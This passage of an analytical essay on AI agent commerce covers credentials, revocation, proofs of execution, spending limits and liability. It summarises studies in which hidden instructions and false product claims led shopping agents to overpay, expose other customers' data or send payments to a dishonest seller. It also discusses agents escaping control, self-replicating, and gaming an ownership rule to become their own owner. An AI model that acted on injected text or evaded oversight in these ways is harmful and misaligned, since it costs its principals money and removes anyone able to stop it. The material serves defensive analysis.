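The EU has a legal answer to the question that Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues left open. Under eIDAS, each member state supervises certain providers of electronic signatures and related services, and publishes a signed list of those it has approved. The European Commission publishes a list of these national lists. A seller in Spain can start from the Commission's list, find Estonia's, and use software to check whether an Estonian provider is on it. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues note that the system is meant for people and legal entities, but think governments could adapt it to agents that act for those people and entities.

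A 2024 revision of eIDAS gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer digital identity wallets, which hold government-backed credentials on a person's phone. Such a wallet could identify the employee who sets the spending limits for a firm's AI agent. The seller, or the firm's bank, would still need evidence that this employee is authorised to spend the firm's money.

On 8 September 2026, FinCEN, the US Treasury office that fights money laundering, and four US banking regulators explained when a bank may use verifiable credentials to check a customer's identity. The text from the credit-union regulator, NCUA (2026), covers mobile driving licences issued by US states and other government-issued credentials. It permits their use for customers who are natural persons, so it doesn't cover companies or agents.

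According to the Federal Reserve (2026), a bank that accepts a private credential is also responsible for ensuring that the issuer authenticates people to the same level as the bank would. The bank therefore has to find out how the issuer works as well as check the signature. This makes private credentials less convenient than the technology would allow, but the rule is sensible, because otherwise a bank could pass its duty to whichever issuer had the weakest checks.

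Trevor Butterworth of Indicio, which sells credential systems, told Biometric Update that the statement gives banks a way to establish "who do we trust to vouch for this buyer". Indicio proposes lists of trusted issuers that agents can read when they first interact. So far it has demonstrated an agent checking a person's credential, but having two unfamiliar agents check each other's authority at commercial scale is still only planned.

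A government's list also applies only within its own jurisdiction. Fisher and McCormack expect the identity programmes of the EU, India, South Korea, China, Japan and the United States to remain different, because they reflect different values and political circumstances. If the data-set seller is Korean and the buyer German, either one of them has to accept a foreign list or they have to find a private company that both accept. A seller with no legal entity, the kind that open registers were supposed to help, can't get a credential from any company register.

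### Are several authorities better than one?

A more modest argument for decentralised identity is that issuers will remain but can be made replaceable. Fisher and McCormack want common rules about what an agent has to prove, and would allow the proof to come from a government, a bank or a blockchain credential. If one issuer raised its prices or shut down, a firm could switch to another.

However, a seller that accepts more issuers also gives fraudsters more places to try. Suppose it accepts a credential from any of five issuers, and each has a 2% chance per year of certifying a fake company, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

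1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%,

compared with 2% for a single issuer. If the seller instead demands matching credentials from two of the five, at least two issuers have to fail, and the chance of that is about 0.4%. The firm can still replace any issuer, but now it has to pay two of them. That may be worthwhile for a large contract, and hardly for a 40-euro file.

Whoever keeps the list of trusted issuers can also become a new central authority. Many certificate authorities serve the web, but a few browser makers decide which ones their browsers accept. Similarly, if most sellers adopted one company's list, that company could exclude an agent from most shops without issuing any credentials itself.

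To find out whether authorities are replaceable in practice, one would first measure concentration. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the issuers' shares of all the credentials that sellers accept, then

1/(s₁² + s₂² + …)

gives the effective number of issuers. Five issuers with 20% each count as five. If one has 80% and four have 5% each, the result is only about 1.5. The same calculation would work for ledgers, resolvers and lists. Counting the 230 methods on W3C's list is no substitute, because nearly everyone might use two of them.

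It would also help to know what a firm pays to change issuers, how long the change takes, and how many sellers accept the new issuer's credentials. The effect of outages could be measured by counting the purchases that fail while the largest provider is down. Sellers could still check existing credentials, but a long outage might delay new ones and revocation notices. If one issuer had 80% of the market and firms needed months to leave it, the critics would be right in practice, even if the standards allowed a thousand issuers. The supporters would have achieved something valuable if firms could switch within a day and keep most of their customers, although firms would still depend on authorities.

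### Tracking through identifiers

An identifier that works everywhere also lets others track its owner across services. Suppose the small firm's agent uses one DID to buy retail prices from one seller, a list of vacant shops in Lyon from a second, and local wage data from a third. Each seller alone learns little, but if the three match the DID in their records, they can guess that the firm plans to open a shop in Lyon. One of them could then charge more for the next file or tip off a competitor.

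Anyone can read sellers' records on a public register without asking for them. The public ratings and payments in the ERC-8004 registers exposed false reviewers, but they would also help a competitor study an honest firm.

Using a different DID with each seller helps prevent an agent's purchases from being linked only if no other identifying detail repeats. A credential from the company register may contain the firm's name. If the agent shows two sellers the same signed bank credential, they can match the signature. Payments from one blockchain wallet would also link the purchases. Wilson warns that data scientists will keep tracking people however they identify themselves, and the timing and subject of the agent's orders might be enough to link them.

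Zero-knowledge proofs can prevent sellers from matching an agent's repeated signatures. The agent creates a fresh proof for each seller that it holds a valid credential from an accepted bank, without showing the credential. Butterworth wants agents to have this protection so that sellers can't use a lasting identity to set personalised prices.

Looking up a DID in a central directory can also show the directory's operator which identifier is being checked, and when. A seller can avoid this by using its own copy of a ledger, or by dealing with agents that use did:key identifiers, which contain the key and so need no lookup. However, an agent using did:key can't replace its key without changing its identifier.

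A seller who can't identify the buyer has nobody to pursue if something goes wrong. One compromise is for the buying firm's bank to certify the buyer anonymously and disclose the firm's name only in a dispute. The seller then has to trust the bank to disclose the name when it should, and the firm has to trust the bank not to disclose it earlier.

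## Whether a verified agent can be relied on to act as authorised

Suppose the seller knows which firm it is dealing with, and the firm's agent has a valid credential to spend up to 50 euros. The seller offers two files of retail prices, one for 40 euros and one for 48, and the cheaper one meets the firm's needs. The seller falsely states on its product page that the 40-euro file is out of date. The agent reads this and buys the 48-euro file.

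The purchase was unwise, but it passed every check. The signatures were valid, the hash matched the seller's offer, and the bank confirmed that 48 was within the firm's limit of 50. The purchase was therefore authorised. It was also authentic, because the firm's own agent made it, and the software executed correctly, since nobody replaced the model or altered its answer.

Any of these can fail on its own. A thief with a copied key can place an order that isn't authentic. An agent that spends 55 euros exceeds its authority. If a hosting company secretly swaps the agent's model for a cheaper one, the agent hasn't executed correctly, even if it buys the right file. Signatures, mandates and proofs of execution can expose such failures. No certificate can show that a decision was sensible, so people have to test how agents decide or limit the damage a bad decision can do.

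### Tests with misleading product pages

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash that followed Google's payment protocol, AP2. They asked it ten times for outdoor basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first all ten times. Without the instruction, it never ranked an irrelevant product first. In another ten trials, a malicious user twice got the agent to reveal somebody else's data. Ten trials of one shopping task are too few to estimate reliably how often the attack succeeds, but they show that it can work while every signature stays valid.

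Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger test. They used Google's published sample code for AP2 v0.2 without changes, filled it with fictional customers, and let the attacker control what a merchant would normally control, chiefly the text of its listings. With the small Gemini Flash-Lite models that the sample agents use, they got these results:

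- In 45 of 50 trials, the text led the agent to look up another customer's payment methods.
- In 28 of 50 trials, the agent put together a cart that didn't match the listing, for example because it contained an extra item or a changed price.
- In 66 of 90 trials, a false claim about a product's availability or successor moved the agent from the cheaper product to a dearer one.

These rates apply to a persistent attacker, because Louck and colleagues rewrote the attack text in rounds. The success rate for looking up payment methods rose from 32% to 60% and then 90%. The false claims worked in only 21 of 90 trials on an older Flash-Lite model, so the newer one was easier to mislead.

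A false claim is harder to defend against than a hidden instruction. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions it finds on a web page. But a shopping agent has to read what merchants say about their stock, and most of it is presumably true. If it ignored all these claims, it would keep trying to buy products that merchants no longer sell.

Some 2026 models did far better than others. All seventeen Google models in the test fell for false claims, at rates between 23% and 73%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 41% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 1.2%. In a separate set of 32 scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro always acted on the false claim, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did so once, and Claude Opus 5 never did. When Claude Opus 5 resisted, it declined to recommend the unfamiliar, more expensive brand, suggested a third product or asked the merchant to confirm availability,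 though a dishonest merchant may just repeat the lie.

Louck and colleagues find that neither the price of a model nor its maker predicts its resistance. The small firm could still look up the results and choose Claude Opus 5, so they go too far in concluding that a purchaser can't specify, verify or buy resistance. However, the firm would have to check again after every update, and the seller or the bank would have no say in its choice.

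The researchers also tested Google's own consumer assistant. It recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials when they pasted a false claim into the chat, but the more expensive one in all twelve trials when it found the same claim on a web page. It never recommended the more expensive product when the page did not contain the claim. There were few trials, but the difference was large, and agents get most of their product information from web pages.

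All these attacks took place in laboratories. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own. They listed 48 threats, rated eight of them high in at least one kind of deployment, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They assume that attackers can't forge signatures and must instead influence what the agent signs. Nobody has yet measured how much money shoppers lose this way.

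### What happened in a simulated market

Agents can also choose badly when nobody lies to them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, where agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in another. If a customer wanted a certain dish and outdoor seating, for example, the customer's agent searched for restaurants, messaged them, received offers and paid.

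They scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer needs and 0 otherwise. The data set is worth 60 euros to the firm, so the right file at 40 euros would score 20, the right file at 48 euros would score 12, and a worthless one at 40 euros would score −40.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash brought customers' total utility close to the best possible. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its result probably understates what it could do.

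Agents also took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would then compete on speed rather than quality. That is plausible, but the percentages don't show how much customers lost. In a companion test of search rankings, the competing businesses were identical. If the offers here were equally alike, customers lost nothing when agents took the first one. The fall in utility with longer lists is better evidence of harm.

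In a further test, one business used fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to send every payment to the dishonest business.

These are 2025 models, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. But the problem has also appeared outside this simulation. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, ABxLab, in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and wording shifted agents' choices substantially and predictably.

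### Proving which model gave an answer

Proofs of execution address a different worry. Suppose the data-set seller advertises that a well-known language model has checked the file for invented numbers. The seller might have used a cheaper model, or written the verdict itself. There are several ways to give the buyer evidence:

| Method | What it proves | Cost for a large model | If another company runs the model |
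|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | A particular model computed this answer from this input | Far too high at present | That company has to produce the proof |
| Model in a secure enclave | Particular code ran on genuine hardware | A few per cent or less | That company has to use an enclave and share its report |
| Repeated execution | Several machines agreed, or nobody proved the result wrong | One full run per machine, or about one run if nobody objects | Others need a copy of the model |
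| Web proof, used in *VET Your Agent* | A particular server sent this answer to this request | At first 16% to 77% slower than a direct call, later two to eight times as slow | Works without that company's help |

For a cryptographic proof, the model's owner first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, such as a hash, which fixes them without revealing them. The owner then runs the model and produces a short proof that the committed weights give the stated answer for a given input. The buyer can check the proof without repeating the computation, but producing it is slow for large models. Allen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which it took about a minute for a network of 18 million parameters, and even a small language model today may have 8 billion. Newer systems can handle language models, but the survey describes them as early-stage.

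Enclaves add far less overhead. According to the same survey, running a model with 8 billion parameters in an enclave added less than 7% overhead, and running a larger model added almost none. But the buyer has to trust the hardware and whoever guards it. Several smaller cloud providers already offer language models that run in enclaves.

Repeated execution is simple in principle. The seller could pay five operators to run the same model and publish the majority's answer, at five times the cost. In a cheaper version, one operator publishes a result and puts down a deposit. Anyone who gets a different result can object, and the two sides then compare their records at the halfway point. If the records match there, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The two sides keep halving the disputed part until a single step is left, which a judge can recompute. A billion steps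 would take about 30 rounds, since 2³⁰ is just over a billion.

Honest operators may get different results too when they repeat a computation. Graphics chips round numbers and may add them in different orders, so the last digits can vary. Developers can force every machine to use the same order, or accept differences within a set tolerance. If the seller used a commercial model, other operators can't repeat the computation because they don't have the weights.

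*VET Your Agent* relies on web proofs for models that sit behind another company's interface. The agent's host contacts the model company's server over an encrypted connection set up jointly with a notary. Neither the host nor the notary can complete the connection alone, and only the host can read the messages. The notary then signs a commitment to the exchange, so the host can show a buyer the question and answer while keeping its access key hidden.

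An execution trace collects such proofs for each step of an agent's work. The researchers built a trading agent that attached a trace to every decision. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average with web proofs for the calls to the agent's language model, and 4.2 seconds when the calls went through an enclave that recorded them. However, the enclave handled the prompts and access keys in readable form. Decisions take longer in long conversations, because the agent sends the whole history with each new message.

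A web proof shows that Anthropic's server, say, sent a certain answer. It doesn't show which model Anthropic ran, so the buyer still has to trust that company. The host can also decide which answers to reveal. Suppose the model wrongly approves a worthless file 10% of the time. A dishonest seller who asks ten times, with independent results, gets at least one approval with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%,

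and can then publish only the approval, with a perfectly genuine proof. An enclave doesn't automatically prevent this. Allen and colleagues warn that an operator can stop an enclave and restart it from an earlier state with different inputs, unless something outside it keeps count.

These methods would have proved that the genuine model read the seller's page and chose the 48-euro file, but none of them would have saved the firm 8 euros.

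### When the seller keeps its code secret

The hash in an enclave's report is of little use to buyers if nobody outside can read the code. It shows only that the program hasn't changed since yesterday, and the program might have sent invented numbers on both days. Allen and colleagues similarly point out that a published hash can assure users that they have the authentic language model, but doesn't show that the model is trustworthy. Even someone with all the weights has no generally effective way to find a back door planted during training.

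Conversely, the gap is just as serious if a program's behaviour is proven but the buyer can't tell whether the seller is running it. The seller could publish a program with a mathematical proof that it never sends a file without first checking the figures against their sources. Even if the proof is flawless, the seller's server could be running a different program. The seller therefore also needs an enclave report with a matching hash to show that the published code is the code now running.

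A language model inside an enclave might close both gaps. Allen and colleagues describe such a system for private documents, in which the model reads a company's tax returns and bank statements and issues a credential certifying that the company meets some requirement. The documents stay secret, and an attestation shows which model read them and where they came from.

The same arrangement could audit secret code. The seller would send its program to the enclave, where a language model would check it for ways of cheating the buyer. If the model found none, the enclave would sign a statement saying so, which would identify the model, its instructions and the program's hash. The buyer would compare that hash with the one in the selling agent's own report. If they match, the agent is running the program that the model audited, and the seller hasn't had to show it to anyone.

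But the auditor is again a language model that reads text written by the party it is supposed to check. Allen and colleagues give the example of a bank statement with hidden text that makes a model misread the balance. They propose accepting documents only if they come directly from the bank's website. That doesn't work for a secret program, because the seller is its only source. The seller could also test different versions of the program on the same model beforehand until one passes. Keeping the auditing model secret would make this harder, but then buyers couldn't judge how good the model was.

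Such an audit would probably be more useful for finding honest mistakes, and better than a hash with no audit. A buyer shouldn't give it as much weight as a review by people who can read the code and have reputations to lose.

### Limits that don't depend on the agent's judgement

The firm can also accept that its agent will sometimes choose badly and limit the payments it can make. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes keeping the money in a program on a blockchain. The program pays only if the agent presents a mandate, signed by its principal, that covers the payment, or if the payment is within standing rules such as a daily maximum. Acharya reports no experiments and concedes that an agent could still act in undesirable ways within its permitted scope.

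A bank can enforce similar rules. These rules work only if the agent can't bypass them. An instruction in the agent's prompt to spend no more than 50 euros doesn't meet this condition, because text on a product page may cause the model to ignore it. A rule in the agent's own software is also little use if the agent can access the key to the firm's wallet, because, as *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* points out, whoever can sign transactions controls the money.

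Louck and colleagues applied two of AP2's rules to the bad purchases that 27 models had made in their tests. A list of permitted payees stopped all 634 payments to the wrong party, and a maximum equal to the displayed price stopped all 534 inflated charges. But 597 carts with an unrequested extra item got through because the total hadn't changed. A tight maximum stopped all 567 purchases of a more expensive product, but a generous one let them through.

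These rules work only if somebody sets them. In AP2's sample code for purchases that a person confirms, both are empty.

The researchers also built a stricter check that compares the cart with the listing the agent saw. It catches extra items and changed prices without interpreting any text. They tested it on 68 purchases in which a false claim had led the agent to a more expensive product. It rejected none, because each cart contained a real product at its advertised price, as the firm's cart did.

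For the data-set purchase, the limits would work like this:

| Limit | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 euros a week | Losing more than 50 euros that week | The 48-euro file, or a worthless file at 40 euros |
| 40 euros for this order | The extra 8 euros | A worthless file at 40 euros |
| List of permitted sellers | Payments to anyone else | False claims by a seller on the list |
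| One-day delay before payment | The whole loss, if somebody spots the problem in time | Anything that nobody checks, or that shows only in use |
| Confirmation before buying the dearer of two suitable files | The extra 8 euros, if the employee reads the question | A worthless file at the lowest price |

A weekly limit of 50 euros caps the loss for one week only. If the agent keeps buying worthless files and nobody notices for ten weeks, the firm can lose 500 euros. A misled agent could also spend 50 euros just before midnight on Sunday and another 50 just after, if the count restarts then. Applying the limit to any seven consecutive days would prevent this.

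A list of permitted sellers would again exclude any the firm doesn't know yet. The firm could instead set a lower limit for unfamiliar sellers, perhaps 10 euros, and require its own approval for anything above that. The data set would then need approval.

A delay is useful only if somebody looks at the order. Suppose an employee's check costs the firm 2.50 euros in wages, one file in ten is worthless, and the employee recognises one in five of those. On average, checking a 40-euro order saves

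40 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.80 euros,

so the firm would do better not to check. For a 4,000-euro order, the same check would save 80 euros. Sellers may also refuse to send the file until the payment is final, and then the employee can examine only the offer.

Louck and colleagues prefer that the agent ask the user whenever it picks a product more expensive than the cheapest suitable one. This rule caught all 68 purchases in which the agent had been misled. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a better product that stated no budget, but none of the eight that stated one. They therefore recommend stating a budget to avoid needless questions. That would be a mistake in the firm's case because the rule treats a budget as approval, so with a 50-euro budget the agent could buy the 48-euro file without asking.

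A spending limit can't cap losses that don't pass through the payment system. An agent might reveal its firm's plans while negotiating, or the firm might open a shop in the wrong town because it relied on invented prices.

One firm's limit also does little to restrain the seller. Many firms may use the same model, so a false claim that misleads one agent may well mislead thousands. A seller that gained an extra 8 euros from each of 10,000 misled agents would make an extra 80,000 euros, and few of the firms would complain about 8 euros.

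## Who answers for an agent and who can stop it

If one of those firms does complain, it needs somebody who can return its money, and other buyers need somebody who can stop the seller's agent before it misleads them too. Such people are hardest to find when only the agent controls its keys. An enclave that shuts out a dishonest developer also shuts out an owner who has found a fault, a court that has ordered a refund and a regulator investigating fraud, because the hardware cannot distinguish between them.

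The four views lead to quite different answers:

| | Withdrawing the agent's authority | Reversing a payment | Finding someone liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and platforms | The bank blocks the agent's payments | Often possible under bank or card rules | The account holder, whom the bank has identified |
| Credentials that agents carry | The issuer revokes the credential, but sellers may learn of it late | Depends on how the agent paid | The principal named in the credential, if the issuer checked |
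| Public registers | The owner can take back the agent's keys or money, but the register can't stop it | Only through escrow or a willing recipient | The owner, if somebody can link the wallet to a person |
| Agents with sole control | Nobody, unless the code provides for it | Only through escrow or a refund rule in the code | Perhaps the builder, the host or whoever profits |

### What happens after a thief copies the key

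Suppose the small firm's bank has signed a credential that lets the firm's agent order up to 50 euros of data a week. Some sellers deliver as soon as they have checked the credential and collect payment that evening. Once an hour, they download the bank's list of revoked credentials. One Thursday, a thief copies the agent's private key:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The thief copies the key |
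| 10:05 | The thief starts ordering a 40-euro file every five minutes, each from a different seller |
| 10:30 | The sellers download the bank's list, which doesn't include the credential yet |
| 10:43 | An employee notices a receipt for a file that nobody at the firm wanted |
| 10:44 | The firm calls the bank, which revokes the credential |
| 11:30 | The sellers download the new list and reject the thief's next order |

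By then the thief has 17 files worth 680 euros, because no seller could see the orders placed with the others. Faster lists could have prevented at most the nine orders after 10:44, worth 360 euros. The thief placed the other orders, worth 320 euros, before anyone at the firm knew of the theft, so an alert for unusual orders might have helped about as much as faster lists. If the sellers had waited for the bank to release each payment, the thief would have received only one file, because the second would have taken the week's total to 80 euros.

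*Provable Authority* (2026) points out that a valid signature and expiry date don't show whether an issuer has since revoked a credential. To find out, the seller needs a live answer or a recently signed status record, and riskier transactions call for a more recent record. A seller might accept an hour-old record when selling a 40-euro file but check directly with the issuing bank before selling a 4,000-euro one. But checking with the bank every time would bring back the dependence on the issuer that portable credentials were supposed to reduce.

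Delays do more damage when agents work faster. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, simulated an agent that kept using a revoked credential 100 times per time step. If a step is one second, these were the results:

- When the credential simply expired after a minute, 6,000 unauthorised requests got through.
- When services checked for revocation at intervals, 2,400 got through.
- When the issuer sent out notices that took five seconds to arrive, 500 got through.
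- When the agent had to renew the credential after every 50 uses, 50 got through.

The first three results are little more than the agent's speed multiplied by the delay. The fourth is more interesting because it doesn't depend on the agent's speed. But someone other than the agent has to count the uses, because a thief won't. If each of the 17 sellers had counted separately, a limit of 50 uses would have made no difference.

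Revocation is even harder when agents hire other agents. Parakhin, who works at the identity company Okta, cites the OpenID Foundation's view that revocation is "largely unsolved" when agents pass on narrower credentials without contacting the issuer. An agent may also have more than one principal. If the small firm shares its agent with a sister company and then withdraws its own permission, the agent should still be able to buy for the sister company. *VERA* (2026) therefore proposes revoking a single act of delegation and leaving any other valid authority in place.

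A thief who copies the key to a blockchain wallet can take all the money in one payment, and the firm has no bank to ask for help. If the wallet belongs to a seller, the thief could also transfer the seller's ERC-8004 token, along with the seller's ratings. Keeping an agent's key in an enclave makes the key harder to steal but also harder to replace.

### When an agent keeps buying after its dismissal

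If a firm withdraws its agent's authority because the agent is making senseless purchases, and the agent keeps buying, the firm may still have to pay. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* that revocation ends an agent's actual authority but not the appearance of authority that its principal has created. A seller who deals with the agent in good faith, without knowing of the revocation, can hold the principal to the contract. They cite *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, in which a man's insanity ended his agent's authority but he remained liable to a trader who didn't know of it.

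The firm has a better defence in the example of the thief, who never had its permission. For dismissed agents, Blycha and colleagues propose credentials that expire quickly and a system that sends revocations to every business using it. Contracts could provide that a recorded revocation counts as notice. That would settle who pays during the delay, but only between businesses that have signed such contracts. For everyone else, Blycha and colleagues acknowledge, legislators would have to decide whether a register entry counts as notice.

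### Who bears the loss from a bad payment

Banks in Britain have to refund customers, including small firms, for payments they didn't authorise. Since October 2024, they have also had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses tricked into paying a fraudster.

RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* describes a case that may fall outside the rules on both unauthorised payments and fraud. A small business lets its agent pay invoices under £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text containing new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. The bank can argue that the business authorised the payment when it set up the agent. The fraud rule covers fraudsters who "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", but this one deceived only software.

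A signed mandate naming the permitted bank accounts would help this business by showing that the owner had never agreed to pay the new account. It wouldn't help the firm whose agent bought the 48-euro file instead of the 40-euro one, because that agent paid the intended seller and stayed within its limit.

UK authentication rules require the payer to know the amount and the payee, but an agent may not choose either until long after its user has logged in. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests that customers could approve certain merchants in advance, though this again rules out unfamiliar ones.

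American businesses have less protection. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, if a bank and a business customer have agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to accept the payment, even if it was unauthorised. Consumers who give an agent their bank credentials are also responsible for transfers that go beyond what they intended, unless they have told the bank that the agent no longer has permission. Credit card users can dispute charges for goods that don't arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears the loss.

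It is much less clear when a user can recover money from the company that provides the agent. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that stays within a $5,000 holiday budget but books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. The airline has delivered what the agent ordered, and no rule determines whether the user should pay for an ambiguous instruction or the provider for a model that misread it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, avoids most of this problem for now by asking the user to approve every purchase.

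Wagman suggests assigning the loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made companies that hadn't adopted chip technology pay for some counterfeit fraud. For the 48-euro file, the seller should bear the loss, because it could simply have told the truth. If the seller has disappeared, the agent's provider is a reasonable second choice, because one improvement could protect thousands of customers. But a firm that had ignored an easy way to set a 40-euro limit would have a weaker claim.

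Whatever the liability rule, someone has to prove what happened. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* predicts that many disputes will depend on who has records of the agent's instructions and actions. Providers and platforms keep most of those records, which gives them an advantage, so a firm that uses agents should keep its own copy of every mandate it gives them.

### Applying the law of agency to software

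For centuries, courts have applied agency law to people who act for others. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses that law as a guide to governing AI agents, but does not claim that courts should apply it to them directly.

The usual penalties don't transfer well to AI agents. Fear of a fine, prison or a bad reputation may keep a human agent honest, but an AI agent doesn't value money or freedom by default. Kolt warns against designing it to do so, because an agent that wants money for itself has a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that values its freedom may resist being switched off. A self-sovereign agent already comes close to having such a conflict of interest, because it has to pay for its own operation.

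A person or company therefore has to be liable. US agency law makes principals liable for wrongs that agents commit within their actual authority, and for harm that results from the principals' own negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent. But a principal's liability often depends on how much control they have, and Kolt quotes a warning that operators could escape liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate". That warning could apply to a builder who seals an agent's keys in an enclave, since doing so gives up about as much control as anyone can.

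Under the negligence rule, releasing an agent that nobody can stop may itself be careless, even if the builder couldn't have intervened later. Blycha and colleagues argue that builders can't defend themselves by saying nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Published incidents have already shown agents exceeding their instructions, and in law the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. Kolt is less sure that a foreseeability test suits such unpredictable systems. He would look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it.

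Recent cases suggest that companies, rather than their software, are responsible for what AI agents do. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year, a US court let a lawsuit proceed on the claim that the software company Workday had acted as an agent of employers when its AI screened job applicants. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, accusing the company of testing these systems without adequate safeguards.

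Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires those who deploy AI to explain their risk controls on request. All of these rules are written for agents with a traceable company or person behind them, so they offer little guidance on agents without one.

### Who counts as the operator

US financial rules for cryptocurrency distinguish people who use it from businesses that exchange or issue it. Regulators have mostly supervised the points where people convert cryptocurrency to and from ordinary money. Allen and colleagues observe that an agent that holds its own keys and trades only with other wallets may never use one of these conversion points.

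Prosecutors argued that developers of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from, had gone beyond writing code and were running a regulated business by keeping the service going. Allen and colleagues ask who the operator would be if an agent set up, paid for and ran such a service itself. They find it unclear whom the authorities could pursue if no person directs its transactions.

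*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, proposes regulating the company that runs the agents' platform, which would have to check identities and prevent money laundering for every agent there. This would work for a platform like Spore.fun, whose agents all ran on Phala's cloud. It would work less well for an agent that rents ordinary servers from several companies, none of which knows what the agent does.

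*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an argument that AI systems should not have legal personhood and that existing liability rules should apply to the people behind them. It is still unsettled how responsibility would pass along the chain when a user's agent hires another agent.

### Agents that nobody can stop

Allen and colleagues worry about what they call unstoppable autonomous agents. Somebody might release one on purpose, or a commercial agent might escape its restrictions and copy itself. The operator of an ordinary platform can suspend a misbehaving agent, but no single party can do that on a blockchain, and a bad rating comes only after the agent has done harm.

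The evidence on whether models can copy themselves is mixed. In tests, models had copied themselves on one machine but couldn't complete the whole process of moving to outside servers. Identity checks were a particular obstacle. In October 2026, Anthropic published *AI Models May Be Capable of Self-Replicating without Access to a Datacenter*, so technical limits may not be safe to rely on for long. Identity checks might then matter more, but people can sell or lend their identities.

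An agent can also lose its owner without escaping. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) compares an agent that contains nothing leading back to its creator to a lost pet without a tag. An agent might also start another agent with no trace of its origin, or a person might build an untraceable agent to avoid liability. The data-set seller's owner could use such an agent to sell worthless files, collect the money through an anonymous wallet and deny any connection.

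Qu and colleagues add that an agent may change so much, and have so many descendants, that investigators can no longer trace harm to anyone's decision. They consider giving self-sovereign agents a limited legal personality, like a company's, so that a court could fine them or order them to carry insurance. But the real owner could then hide behind the agent. They therefore prefer letting authorities freeze or seize an agent's money, while those who help deploy it or profit from it remain liable.

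### Why a duty of human ownership can fail

*Agent Inheritance Protocol*, the work of speculative design mentioned earlier, explores the seemingly simpler option of requiring every agent to have a human owner. Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional Ethereum standard dated 2035, then looked for ways to defeat it. They found possible failures by reasoning, and have no evidence of how often these would happen.

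An agent can continue to trade after its owner dies or loses the only copy of a key. If a small firm's owner died, an executor could take the death certificate to the bank and have the agent's payments stopped, but there is no equivalent office for a blockchain wallet.

The fictional standard requires each agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry records the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If nobody does, verified humans vote on a new owner. A thief could bribe officials to declare a living owner dead, so the next version requires several witnesses who have put down deposits. It also delays each transfer to give an owner wrongly declared dead time to object.

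In the last round, the agent obeys the rules. It buys identity credentials on a grey market and hires people to pass the biometric tests. It then names a wallet it controls as the heir to its ownership. When the real owner dies, the agent becomes its own owner, and the register shows a verified human owner whom nobody can find.

The duty fails because the register can check only that a human identity is attached to the agent, not that a person is in charge of it. Better tests of whether the owner is human wouldn't entirely fix this, because the agent could pay a real person 50 euros a month to act as owner. That person might have no idea what the agent does and no money to compensate its victims. A regulator could ask owners to prove now and then that they can stop their agents, but a paid owner could pass the test by pressing the stop button when the agent told them to. An agent could also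 ignore the standard, since nothing on an open blockchain forces it to comply.

Ownership rules would still have some use, even though they would be least effective against the agents that critics fear most. Most developers want to make money openly, and a rule would give their customers somebody to sue.

### Ways to keep some outside control

Supporters of self-sovereign agents can give up part of an agent's exclusive control to make it easier to stop or to compensate its victims:

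| Measure | Exclusive control given up | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| Timed recovery | All of it, once the delay is over | Whoever can start the recovery |
| Shared keys | Control over money, operation or both | The keyholders |
| Required deposit | Control over the deposited money | Whoever decides claims |
| Required insurance | None at first, unless the insurer demands a way to stop the agent | Insurers |
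| Pressure on hosts | Control over whether the agent runs, but not over its keys | Cloud companies and governments |
| Pressure on exchanges and stablecoin issuers | Practical use of the money, but not the keys | Those companies and governments |

TEE_HEE's builders limited its exclusive control to a week, a simple form of timed recovery. A selling agent could instead let its owner request the keys at any time and receive them seven days later. Customers who had paid in advance could withdraw their money in the meantime. But if the agent was selling ten worthless 40-euro files a day, it would take another 2,800 euros before the owner could act. A shorter delay would reduce this loss but give customers less time to withdraw.

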